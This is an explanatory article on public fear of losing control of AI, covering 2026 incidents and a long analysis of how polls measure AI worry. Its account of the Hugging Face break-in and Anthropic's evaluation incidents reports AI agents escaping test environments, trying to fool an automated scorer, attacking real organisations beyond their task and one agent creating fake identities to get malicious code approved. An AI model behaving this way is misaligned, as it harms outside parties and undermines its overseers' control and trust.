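# Public unease about advanced AI in politics and religion: what people fear losing, how the fear is measured, and what it changes

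## What "losing control" of AI means, and how the fear reached a wide public

Public unease about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry, among people who neither build nor study the technology, that humans will lose control of AI, or lose control of their own lives because of it. It mostly concerns the kind of software behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. Companies have since extended that software into AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The fear that such systems might escape their makers' control was once confined to a small circle of researchers and to science fiction. In 2025 and 2026 it appeared in sermons, party politics, local ballots and a papal encyclical, a formal teaching letter from the pope. The evidence is richest for the United States.

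People who say they are afraid of losing control of AI may mean any of three things.

*Machine loss of control* means that AI systems act against or outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. On a small scale, a man might ask an AI agent to clear old newsletters out of his mailbox, see it deleting letters from his lawyer, and type "stop", but the agent carries on. Specialists worry about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks and that nobody could switch off.

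*Concentrated control* means that a few companies or governments decide how to build and use AI, and everyone else has little say, even though the software may do exactly what its owner wants. For example, if all the pupils in a school district use one company's tutoring chatbot, the company could change which historical topics the chatbot will discuss, and the teachers would find out from the pupils. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has this kind of control in mind when he describes the races between the United States and China and between companies as a fight for domination. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* carried his remarks in Romanian from the magazine WIRED.

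*Loss of personal agency* is the weakening of a person's ability to judge and decide for herself, which some fear AI will cause. For example, someone might start by asking a chatbot to soften a difficult message to her sister, and a year later be unable to answer her sister without it, though no machine has disobeyed her and no company has forced her. Public writing seldom separates this fear from the others. *The age of AI anxiety*, a Hindustan Times column, describes a turn during 2026 from talk of living with AI to talk of AI "overpowering our lives", a phrase that could describe either a user's dependence on AI or a rogue machine.

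The remedies a person will accept depend partly on which of these she fears. Someone who fears only concentrated control might be satisfied with a breakup of the largest AI companies, a publicly owned AI laboratory, or an elected board with a veto over new products. None of these measures makes an AI agent easier to stop, and a public laboratory could lose control of its systems just as a private one could. Someone who fears only losing control of the machines might gladly confine the most advanced systems to two or three closely inspected firms, which would create the concentration that the first person fears. Neither approach would help the woman who cannot write to her sister.

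### From the open letters of 2023 to the Hugging Face break-in

Losing control of AI was the first of these fears to get a public campaign. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Elon Musk signed it. No pause followed, and six months later, according to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*, people were calling it "the great AI 'pause' that wasn't". In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

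Both texts were about systems that did not yet exist, which limited their force. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 was also about a system that did not yet exist. It called for a ban until scientists agree that the technology is safe and the public backs it, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

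On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test. They got out through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a short account of the incident. Down To Earth reported that about 1,200 agents had begun exchanging messages on a shared board and that some 700 of them coordinated the attack. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei, who takes the episode very seriously, describes the economic damage as minimal.

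Sources besides OpenAI support the core facts. Hugging Face wrote its own post-mortem, and Adrien Carreira, an employee who worked on it, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. The independence of that analysis was limited because OpenAI requested it and confined it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

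In July the explanation was that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. By September, Down To Earth was reporting that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it. Neither explanation involves an intent to do harm. Amodei still found it alarming that agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

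This break-in is hard to classify because it fits two kinds of lost control. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so it looks like machine loss of control. But OpenAI made the choices that led up to it. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the company was running the models with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it had also missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and had failed to act on them. Hugging Face and its users had no say in any of this and bore the consequences, which is what people who fear concentrated control object to.

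OpenAI concluded that the break-in was a failure of alignment (the work of making an AI system's aims match its makers' intentions) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto calls the distinction between "autonomous behavior from an uncontrollable technology" and industry-wide negligence irrelevant to his argument about why calls for a slowdown found an audience. The distinction matters a great deal, though, for choosing a remedy. Fines and liability would make a careless company more careful, but they would not give its engineers a way to train an agent that stays within bounds.

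### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents, covering six runs, in which a Claude model had got into the real systems of outside organisations. Each test was a game in which the model had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, but they did, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

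The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it continued after writing in its reasoning that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and was run by 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An internal research model got into one company's application but stopped on its own after working out that the target was unrelated to the exercise.

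Anthropic calls all this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the models were doing the task they had been set and usually held a false belief about where they were. That fairly describes most of what Anthropic reports, but it fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well. Anthropic says that in those runs the model took the real company to be part of the challenge, yet its detailed account records that reasoning in only two of the four.

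The evidence is also thinner than in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic found the incidents, investigated them with Irregular and wrote the account. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had noticed nothing, so there was no victim's report to compare with Anthropic's account, and an outside review by METR was still under discussion. Down To Earth mentions a similar incident at Meta, and a case in which Britain's AI Security Institute documented an agent creating fake identities to get malicious code approved.

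### September's warnings from inside the industry

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years on model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before he owned any of its shares, so he had no financial stake in the company. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about the pressure to do so as the race intensified.

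Most coverage treated Coxon's warning as one about machines, but he also objected to who gets to decide, writing that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its office chat). His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Hubinger putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and conceding that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

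Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And there was the Hugging Face break-in, which he asked every company to treat as its own. He proposed three steps:

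1. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each leading AI company. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

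Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. *Experts* (Christian, 2026) reported to Catholic readers on 23 September that close to 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace development. The day before, President Trump had told the United Nations that he meant to encourage the technology rather than "rein it in".

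By then the subject had spread well beyond the technology press. On 12 September, Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described intense worry about AI in offices and around dinner tables. Three days later the British church newspaper Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists for their views in *AI takeover*. One of them, Gavin Merrifield, said he was "a little cynical" about calls for caution from AI companies that came just as AI share prices looked shaky. In November, the Dutch historian Bregman (2026) admitted in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that he had once thought young researchers who devoted their careers to rogue AI were wasting their talent.

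### Events and forecasts

Readers who saw the story in September usually got events and predictions together. Evangelicals Now, for example, gave Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in one sentence and reported the attack on Hugging Face in the next. Both sides have documented the attack, but the figure is one man's personal estimate of something that has never happened.

The insiders were clearer about this than much of the coverage. Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, and that the worst they could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. Hubinger agreed that today's models are not an extinction threat. They fear later systems. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, a swarm like the one in July could take over the entire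 internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing at the recent speed and that agents remain about as badly aligned as the ones in July. He also claimed that recursive self-improvement is already "starting to happen," but the evidence for this comes largely from the companies' own accounts of their work.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, told WIRED that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers, such as the use of AI in running nuclear plants, are not rigorously assessed (Mediafax also carried the remarks). Bregman defends the forecasters on their track record, arguing that the people who sounded absurd about AI ten years ago have repeatedly been right and the reasonable-sounding sceptics wrong. That is a good reason to take their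 views on the speed of progress seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept a probability of extinction, because there are no past cases against which to check that kind of prediction.

### Two objections to one plan

Amodei's proposal drew critics who shared his dislike of the race but agreed on little else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to the industry policing itself. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator doing similar work there for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, the US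 consumer-protection and competition agency, hold the companies liable for the harm their products cause.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, starts from the fear that humans will lose control of AI. He was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Amodei (2026) reported in November that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a law that would require evaluators, audits and speed limits on AI self-improvement. Such a law would supply much of the compulsion that Karpf found missing, though it would not settle his complaint that the industry is drafting its own rules. It would reassure thezvi only if the regulator demanded far more than Anthropic does, because he thinks that even Anthropic's best safety standards are "woefully inadequate" and that the company is racing to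 superintelligence to set a good example.

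## What survey questions about AI worry measure

American news sites covered the warnings of September 2026 together with polls, which seemed to disagree because the pollsters had asked people for different things. Two articles, both accurate, show the difference. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll in which most adults saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Three months earlier, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, had described a poll by the magazine The Argument in which hardly any voters counted AI among their most important issues.

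A question about AI can ask for any of five:

- *Concern* is how worried people say they are about a stated danger. In March 2026, 80% of American adults told the interviewers of Quinnipiac University Poll, for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI.
- *Judged likelihood* is how probable people think an outcome is. In the poll that Jain described, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.
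- *Judgment of AI as good or bad* is a verdict on the technology as a whole. In October, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which reported a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the research company Ipsos.
- *Priority* is how highly people rank an issue against others. Only 6% of The Argument's voters listed AI as one of their top two issues.
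- *Preferred policy* is what people want someone to do. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll under the same title as the one in March, 86% wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development.

A person can sincerely give survey answers that look contradictory. Suppose a retired nurse thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI will someday wipe people out. She is very concerned, because one in twenty is a high risk for that outcome, but if an interviewer asks whether extinction is likely, she says no. She thinks AI is a good thing on the whole, since a chatbot explains her hospital letters. Her top two issues are rent and the price of insulin, but she would vote for a law that slowed the AI companies down. A reporter could describe her as terrified, calm, enthusiastic or indifferent, depending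 on which answer he used.

### Extinction in five polls

In September, 73% of adults in Quinnipiac's sample were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October, 33% of the ABC/Post/Ipsos sample saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. In The Argument's poll, which ran from 29 May to 3 June, 27% called extinction likely, a little over a third of Quinnipiac's figure.

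Much of the gap arises because people can worry about an outcome without thinking it likely. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction at more than 10%, is clearly worried about it. But most people wouldn't call a 10 or 15% chance "likely", so he might well have been among the 73% who did not choose that answer to The Argument's question.

Quinnipiac's wording also makes concern easy to report. Respondents were asked about worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, so they had to accept only that this is possible. The 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned, and "somewhat concerned" can cover anything from worry that disrupts sleep to polite agreement with the interviewer.

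Respondents to the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll rated extinction alongside several other risks, including hacking of secure computer systems, which 73% called a high risk, and the elimination of many jobs, which 65% did. The list let them compare risks, and extinction looks remote next to hacking, which OpenAI's agents had already done that summer.

Politico's pollster, the London firm Public First, used a graded scale. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of 2,064 adults thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. A reporter could therefore accurately cite 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers are combined. The two accounts also word the top answer differently. The Blaze says those 17% believe that AI "will almost certainly" destroy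 humanity, whereas Landymore says they are almost certain that it *could*, which is a much weaker belief.

YouGov found the lowest level of concern. Between 18 February and 1 March, it asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they worried that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned while 45% were not. The question did not single out AI, it used "will" instead of "could", and YouGov asked it before most of the year's alarming news. Any of these could account for much of the 32-point difference from Quinnipiac's result.

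| Poll, all 2026 | What people rated | Broadest count | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | 38% |
| Politico, from The Blaze, September | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 37% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, from The Pulse of NH, October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | – | 33% |
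| The Argument, from Jain, May–June | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | – | 27% |
| YouGov, February–March | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% | 14% |

In the four polls that asked Americans about AI by name, between 27% and 38% gave the strongest answers, and perhaps another third reported some worry. This range is a more useful summary than any of the headlines. The polls agree only roughly, since "very concerned" and "high risk" are answers to different questions. The five polls also differ in date, method and population, so they can't prove that wording causes a gap. That would take a survey experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different questions in the same week.

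### What 25% of voters left off their list

The Argument's poll is unusual because it measured likelihood and priority in the same people. Jain reports that 25% of voters called extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. As a share of the 27% who called it likely, that is 25 ÷ 27, or about 93%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anything from 89 to 96%.)

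The remaining 2% of voters, about 60 people in a sample of 3,008, believed that extinction was likely and also ranked AI in their top two. They make up about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely. Among the other voters, roughly 5 to 6% put AI in their top two. Too few people ranked AI that high to tell the two rates apart. Believing that AI will probably end the human race seems to have had almost no effect on where a voter ranked it.

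Jain sums this up as "don't care", but there are more charitable interpretations. A voter who can pick only two issues may choose problems that a government could do something about by next year. She may also have answered "likely" about something she imagines happening in her great-grandchildren's time. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. *Proceed with Caution*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way, is consistent with this. It found that voters worried most about their families, finances and personal data, and less about the pace of AI or competition with China.

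Answers about priority depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an open question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", people have to think of AI for themselves. If they must pick two issues from a list, they have to choose AI over issues like inflation and health care. A question about AI alone requires no such choice. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters call it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Respondents didn't have to weigh this against other issues, and the question included job protection, which many people would want even from a candidate who never mentioned AI. The 81% and the 6% are compatible, but only the 6% helps predict what people will have in mind when they vote.

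### Speed

There are also two kinds of questions about pace. Some ask respondents to judge how fast AI is moving, and others ask what companies should do about it.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", with 16% not sure. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same in both polls, but the share who thought the pace was right or too slow was 35% in the AP-NORC poll and 21% in Pew's. This suggests that an easy way to answer "not sure" mostly drew people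 who would otherwise have said the pace was fine, though the inference is tentative because the polls were eight months apart. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a higher figure of 71% from YouGov and The Economist.

Preferences about what to do vary much more. Quinnipiac gave people four options for American AI companies, and 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% said they should slow down. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or gave no answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that Americans want to slow AI down but very few want to stop it. The most likely reason for the difference is that Quinnipiac's "stop" option was closer to a pause, which a cautious person could choose without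 wanting to get rid of the technology.

Politico's respondents could choose only between pausing and continuing; 48% chose to pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know. People who wanted to slow down without pausing had to pick one of those options or say they did not know. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Almost a third had no view or gave none.

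A politician who wants to claim public support for a slowdown can therefore cite 77%, 55% or 48% from polls in the same month. All three polls found more support than opposition, but the margin depends heavily on whether the pollster offered a middle option and a "don't know" option.

Pollsters get the largest majorities when they write a trade-off into the options. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% want companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, while 23% want them to go fast even if that leads to mistakes. This wording favors the slower option, since few people would want mistakes. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 voters favor a careful approach and 2 in 10 favor rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. People may still want the option they reject. When Gallup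 asked in 2025 without making people choose, 79% of Americans said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and large majorities of both parties also wanted to keep rules on AI safety.

The poll that accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 had a narrower subject: how people saw the benefits, risks, timing and governance of advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the survey of 2,000 adults, which the firm conducted for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October. A year later the firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligent AI for them as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building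 it and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it.

The 58% opposition to building superintelligence is compatible with the CBS finding. People can oppose a machine that would outwit them, which does not exist, and still want to keep the chatbot that helps with their tax return. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can fairly claim that 58% as a majority, though most voters had probably heard the term defined a few seconds before they answered.

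### Control by whom, and over what

In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Hardly anyone would argue for the opposite, so the figure is not very informative by itself. Comparing it with the answers about other goals is more useful. About as many adults gave that much importance to protecting the country's workforce. About half did so for promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for not slowing down.

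"Human control" could mean keeping machines under control or having elected officials, rather than chief executives, make the decisions. Quinnipiac came closer to separating the fears by asking people to choose which concerned them more. Humans using AI to harm humanity concerned 52% more, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion.

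A forced choice measures which of two worries is bigger, not how big either one is, so this result doesn't show that only a third of Americans fear rogue machines. CBS News, which let people rate the dangers separately, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about misuse by humans. Misuse ranked higher in both polls.

Another weakness of the forced choice is that "humans" could mean a teenager with a chatbot, a foreign army or the owners of the AI companies. Someone who mainly fears concentrated control must therefore give the same answer as someone who fears that AI will help burglars.

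Some polls ask specifically about loss of personal agency, and they find widespread concern. In April 2025, 83% of the adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves, including 54% who were very concerned. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That is nearly double the share who saw a high risk of extinction in the same poll, and the two figures are directly comparable because both questions used the same scale. People may think extinction is the worse outcome, but they find a loss of agency much easier to believe.

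### Good for me, bad for everyone

Judgments of AI as good or bad also depend on whether the question is about society or the respondent's own life. The ABC/Post/Ipsos respondents split 57% to 42% against AI when asked about society, and 50% to 49% in its favour when asked about themselves. YouGov similarly found that 43% thought AI had harmed society and 29% thought it had helped, while 30% reported a positive effect on their own lives and 26% a negative one.

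The tense of the question also matters. Quinnipiac asks whether AI *will* do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and in September 53% expected more harm. Reuters/Ipsos asks what AI *is* doing to society. Only 39% called its impact negative and 11% called it positive, so half of the sample gave neither answer. Someone who has so far used AI for recipes but has read about the Hugging Face break-in could give a positive answer about the present and a negative one about the future.

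### Questions that push people toward an answer

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them, out of politeness or to get through the questionnaire, which survey researchers call agreement bias. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports an Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults agreed that products and services using AI "make me nervous", and 63% expected to use AI tools more in the future. Both may be true, since people do use things that make them nervous. But agreement bias could also have raised both figures. A survey could test for it by giving half of the sample the reverse statement, that AI products make them feel at ease.

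Yes-or-no questions carry the same risk, and a pollster can make it worse by supplying arguments for yes. One question in *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, was whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". The question included two frightening examples and no reassuring one. Among adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

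A sponsor's stake in the result is a reason to check a poll's wording, but not always a reason to reject its findings. Demand Progress also found that 76% want companies to prove their systems safe before release. Quinnipiac, which does not campaign on the issue, found 86% support for independent safety standards with a question that mentioned a downside. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that argues for a more cautious path, found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible, as TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports. Its description of the careful approach mentioned keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. Fox News left terrorists out of its question the following year and still found 8 in 10 in favour of care. The results are lopsided because one option sounds prudent and the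 other reckless, and any pollster who uses that form of question will get a lopsided result. Sponsors also decide which of their results to publish, and outsiders cannot check that by reading the wording.

Some survey answers are opinions formed on the spot, because pollsters ask about things that many respondents have never considered and most people answer anyway. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 19% of adults said they knew hardly anything about AI. Of these, 70% were very or somewhat concerned about it, and only 4% declined to give a level of concern. These people may still have held their view for years, since people can fear things they don't understand. The April 2025 poll gives better evidence of little-considered opinions. Asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests, 54% said they didn't know enough to say, but only 18% of the same sample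 gave no opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Opinions that people improvise in this way are honest but easy to change. A person may answer differently next month, or after a question that reminds her of something unpleasant. For this reason, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) gives people information before it asks for their views. Its questionnaire on AI explains, for example, that some programs have violated regulations without instructions to do so, given incorrect information and unintentionally treated some groups in a biased way. Readers are then better prepared to judge a proposal, but because they have just read a list of failures, they no longer resemble voters who haven't.

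### Scales of AI anxiety

Psychologists measure fear of AI with scales. Respondents mark how much they agree with each of a series of statements, and the researcher adds up or averages their answers. If someone misreads one statement, their other answers dilute the error. Unlike with a single poll question, the researcher can also check whether the answers correlate, as they should if all the statements concern one feeling.

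Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang, two researchers in Taiwan, built a widely used AI anxiety scale. Its 21 statements cover four kinds of anxiety: about having to learn to use AI, about losing work to it, about what it may do in society (misuse, malfunction, machines that act on their own), and about humanlike machines. Loss of control over machines is a small part of the scale. Someone who dreads training courses and can't stand the look of humanoid robots could score high without having thought about superintelligence. The total is therefore a poor substitute for Quinnipiac's 73%, though the four group scores may help explain that figure.

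Like the Ipsos "nervous" question, the scales can be skewed by agreement bias. If every statement expresses a fear, people who tend to agree with statements will get higher anxiety scores, and this bias adds up across the statements, whereas random errors would cancel out. Researchers also often give the scales to students or to the staff of particular organisations. Those samples are fine for studying how anxiety relates to behaviour, but they can't be used to estimate how many Americans are anxious.

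### When a change is real

Quinnipiac has put its harm-or-good question to national samples three times, which makes it one of the few trends available.

| Month of poll | Adults in sample | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1,562 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 1,397 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 1,202 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The September sample size is from the Turkish daily Cumhuriyet, in *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

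Before reading anything into these numbers one has to allow for sampling error, the gap between a poll result and the true figure that comes from asking only some people. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If a pollster drew many samples and put a 95% margin of error around each result, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true figure. The margin is widest when the result is 50%, where a sample of 1,397 gives ±2.6 points.

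Pollsters have to adjust real samples. If too few young people answer the phone, for example, the pollster counts each of them more heavily, which makes the result less stable. The design effect is the factor by which such adjustments inflate the variance, and the margin of error is multiplied by its square root. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) gives a design effect of 1.67 for its survey of 1,320 adults. Without the adjustment, the margin would be ±2.7 points. Multiplying that by √1.67, or about 1.29, yields almost exactly the ±3.48 points that Annenberg reports.

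Quinnipiac's published margins of error aren't directly comparable. For March 2026 it reports ±3.3 points "including the design effect", which implies a design effect of about 1.6. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) of May, with 1,316 adults and a margin of ±3.4, implies the same. For April 2025 it reports ±2.5, which is what the simple formula gives with no design effect, so that poll looks more precise than it was. With the same design effect, its margin would be about ±3.1, and the September 2026 poll's would be about ±3.6.

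A change between two polls has sampling error from both. One squares the two margins, adds them and takes the square root:

- From April 2025 to March 2026 the "more harm" share rose by 11 points. The margin on the change is √(3.1² + 3.3²), or about 4.5. The rise is real.
- From March to September 2026 it fell by 2 points, with a margin of just under 5. That is no detectable change.
- From April 2025 to September 2026 it rose by 9 points, again with a margin of just under 5, so the rise has lasted.

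Most of the net movement behind the rise was from having no opinion to having a negative one. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share with no opinion fell by 7 points, well outside its margin of error, while the "more good" share fell by 4, just inside its margin. Quinnipiac polled different people each time, so its results can't show which individuals changed their views.

The lack of change from March to September is the more surprising result, since the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation both happened in that period. But the question is about daily life, and a person can become much more afraid of superintelligence without expecting more trouble from the software on her phone.

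Some apparent trends compare answers to different questions. In April 2025, 59% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more good than harm for "medical advances". In March 2026, 43% said so, but the question was then about "health care", which includes insurance claims and waiting rooms. Similarly, 80% were concerned about AI in March and 73% in September, but this does not show that concern fell, because the September question was about human survival.

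Some other reported trends are small enough to be sampling error. According to The Straits Times, 39% of Americans thought in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, sampling error alone could explain a change of up to roughly 4 points, even without any design effect. In Fox News polls, the share of voters extremely or very worried about AI rose 7 points in two years to 63%, which is more than sampling error would likely explain if both samples were about 1,000. But with dozens of questions in every poll, a few changes will exceed the margin by chance. The margin also doesn't account for problems unrelated to sample size, such as loaded wording or a tendency for people who dislike technology to ignore pollsters' text messages.

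Margins of error widen quickly for subgroups of a sample. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the margin for the 800 employed adults was ±4.3 points. If a pollster compares two groups of 400 people, with a design effect like Quinnipiac's, a gap in worry of less than about 9 points could be sampling error.

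## Who is worried, and the part played by jobs, distrust and lack of say

Worry about AI is spread fairly evenly across American society. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, between 72% and 82% of people in each generation said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, as did 78% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats. Groups differed more in how strongly they felt. Some 44% of women were very concerned, compared with 32% of men, as were 49% of Democrats, compared with 28% of Republicans.

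A person's background predicts little about how worried they are about AI. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a survey that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025 with 403 Americans from its own online recruitment platform. They rated 16 possible dangers of AI, one at a time and in random order, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Half read a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. Each person's overall score was the average of their 16 ratings.

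Travis M. then ran a regression, which estimates how well several traits together predict a score. Twelve traits, including age, education, income, politics and religiosity, accounted for 8% of the variation. Being a woman and being spiritual each predicted slightly more concern. Political views did not predict concern, although Quinnipiac found a party gap five months later. The parties may have moved apart in between, or the sample of 403 volunteers may have missed the gap.

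Commentators usually blame the worry on fear for jobs, distrust of the people in charge, fear of depending on AI, or the burden that data centres place on people living nearby. If one of these is the main cause, the people most exposed to it should worry most. Quinnipiac's March poll provides a rough test of this.

| Group | Very concerned about AI | Expect AI to reduce jobs | Concerned AI may make own job obsolete (workers only) | AI's leaders do not represent their interests |
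|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 32% | 65% | 23% | 49% |
| Women | 44% | 74% | 39% | 45% |
| Republicans | 28% | 61% | 26% | 35% |
| Independents | 42% | 73% | 34% | 54% |
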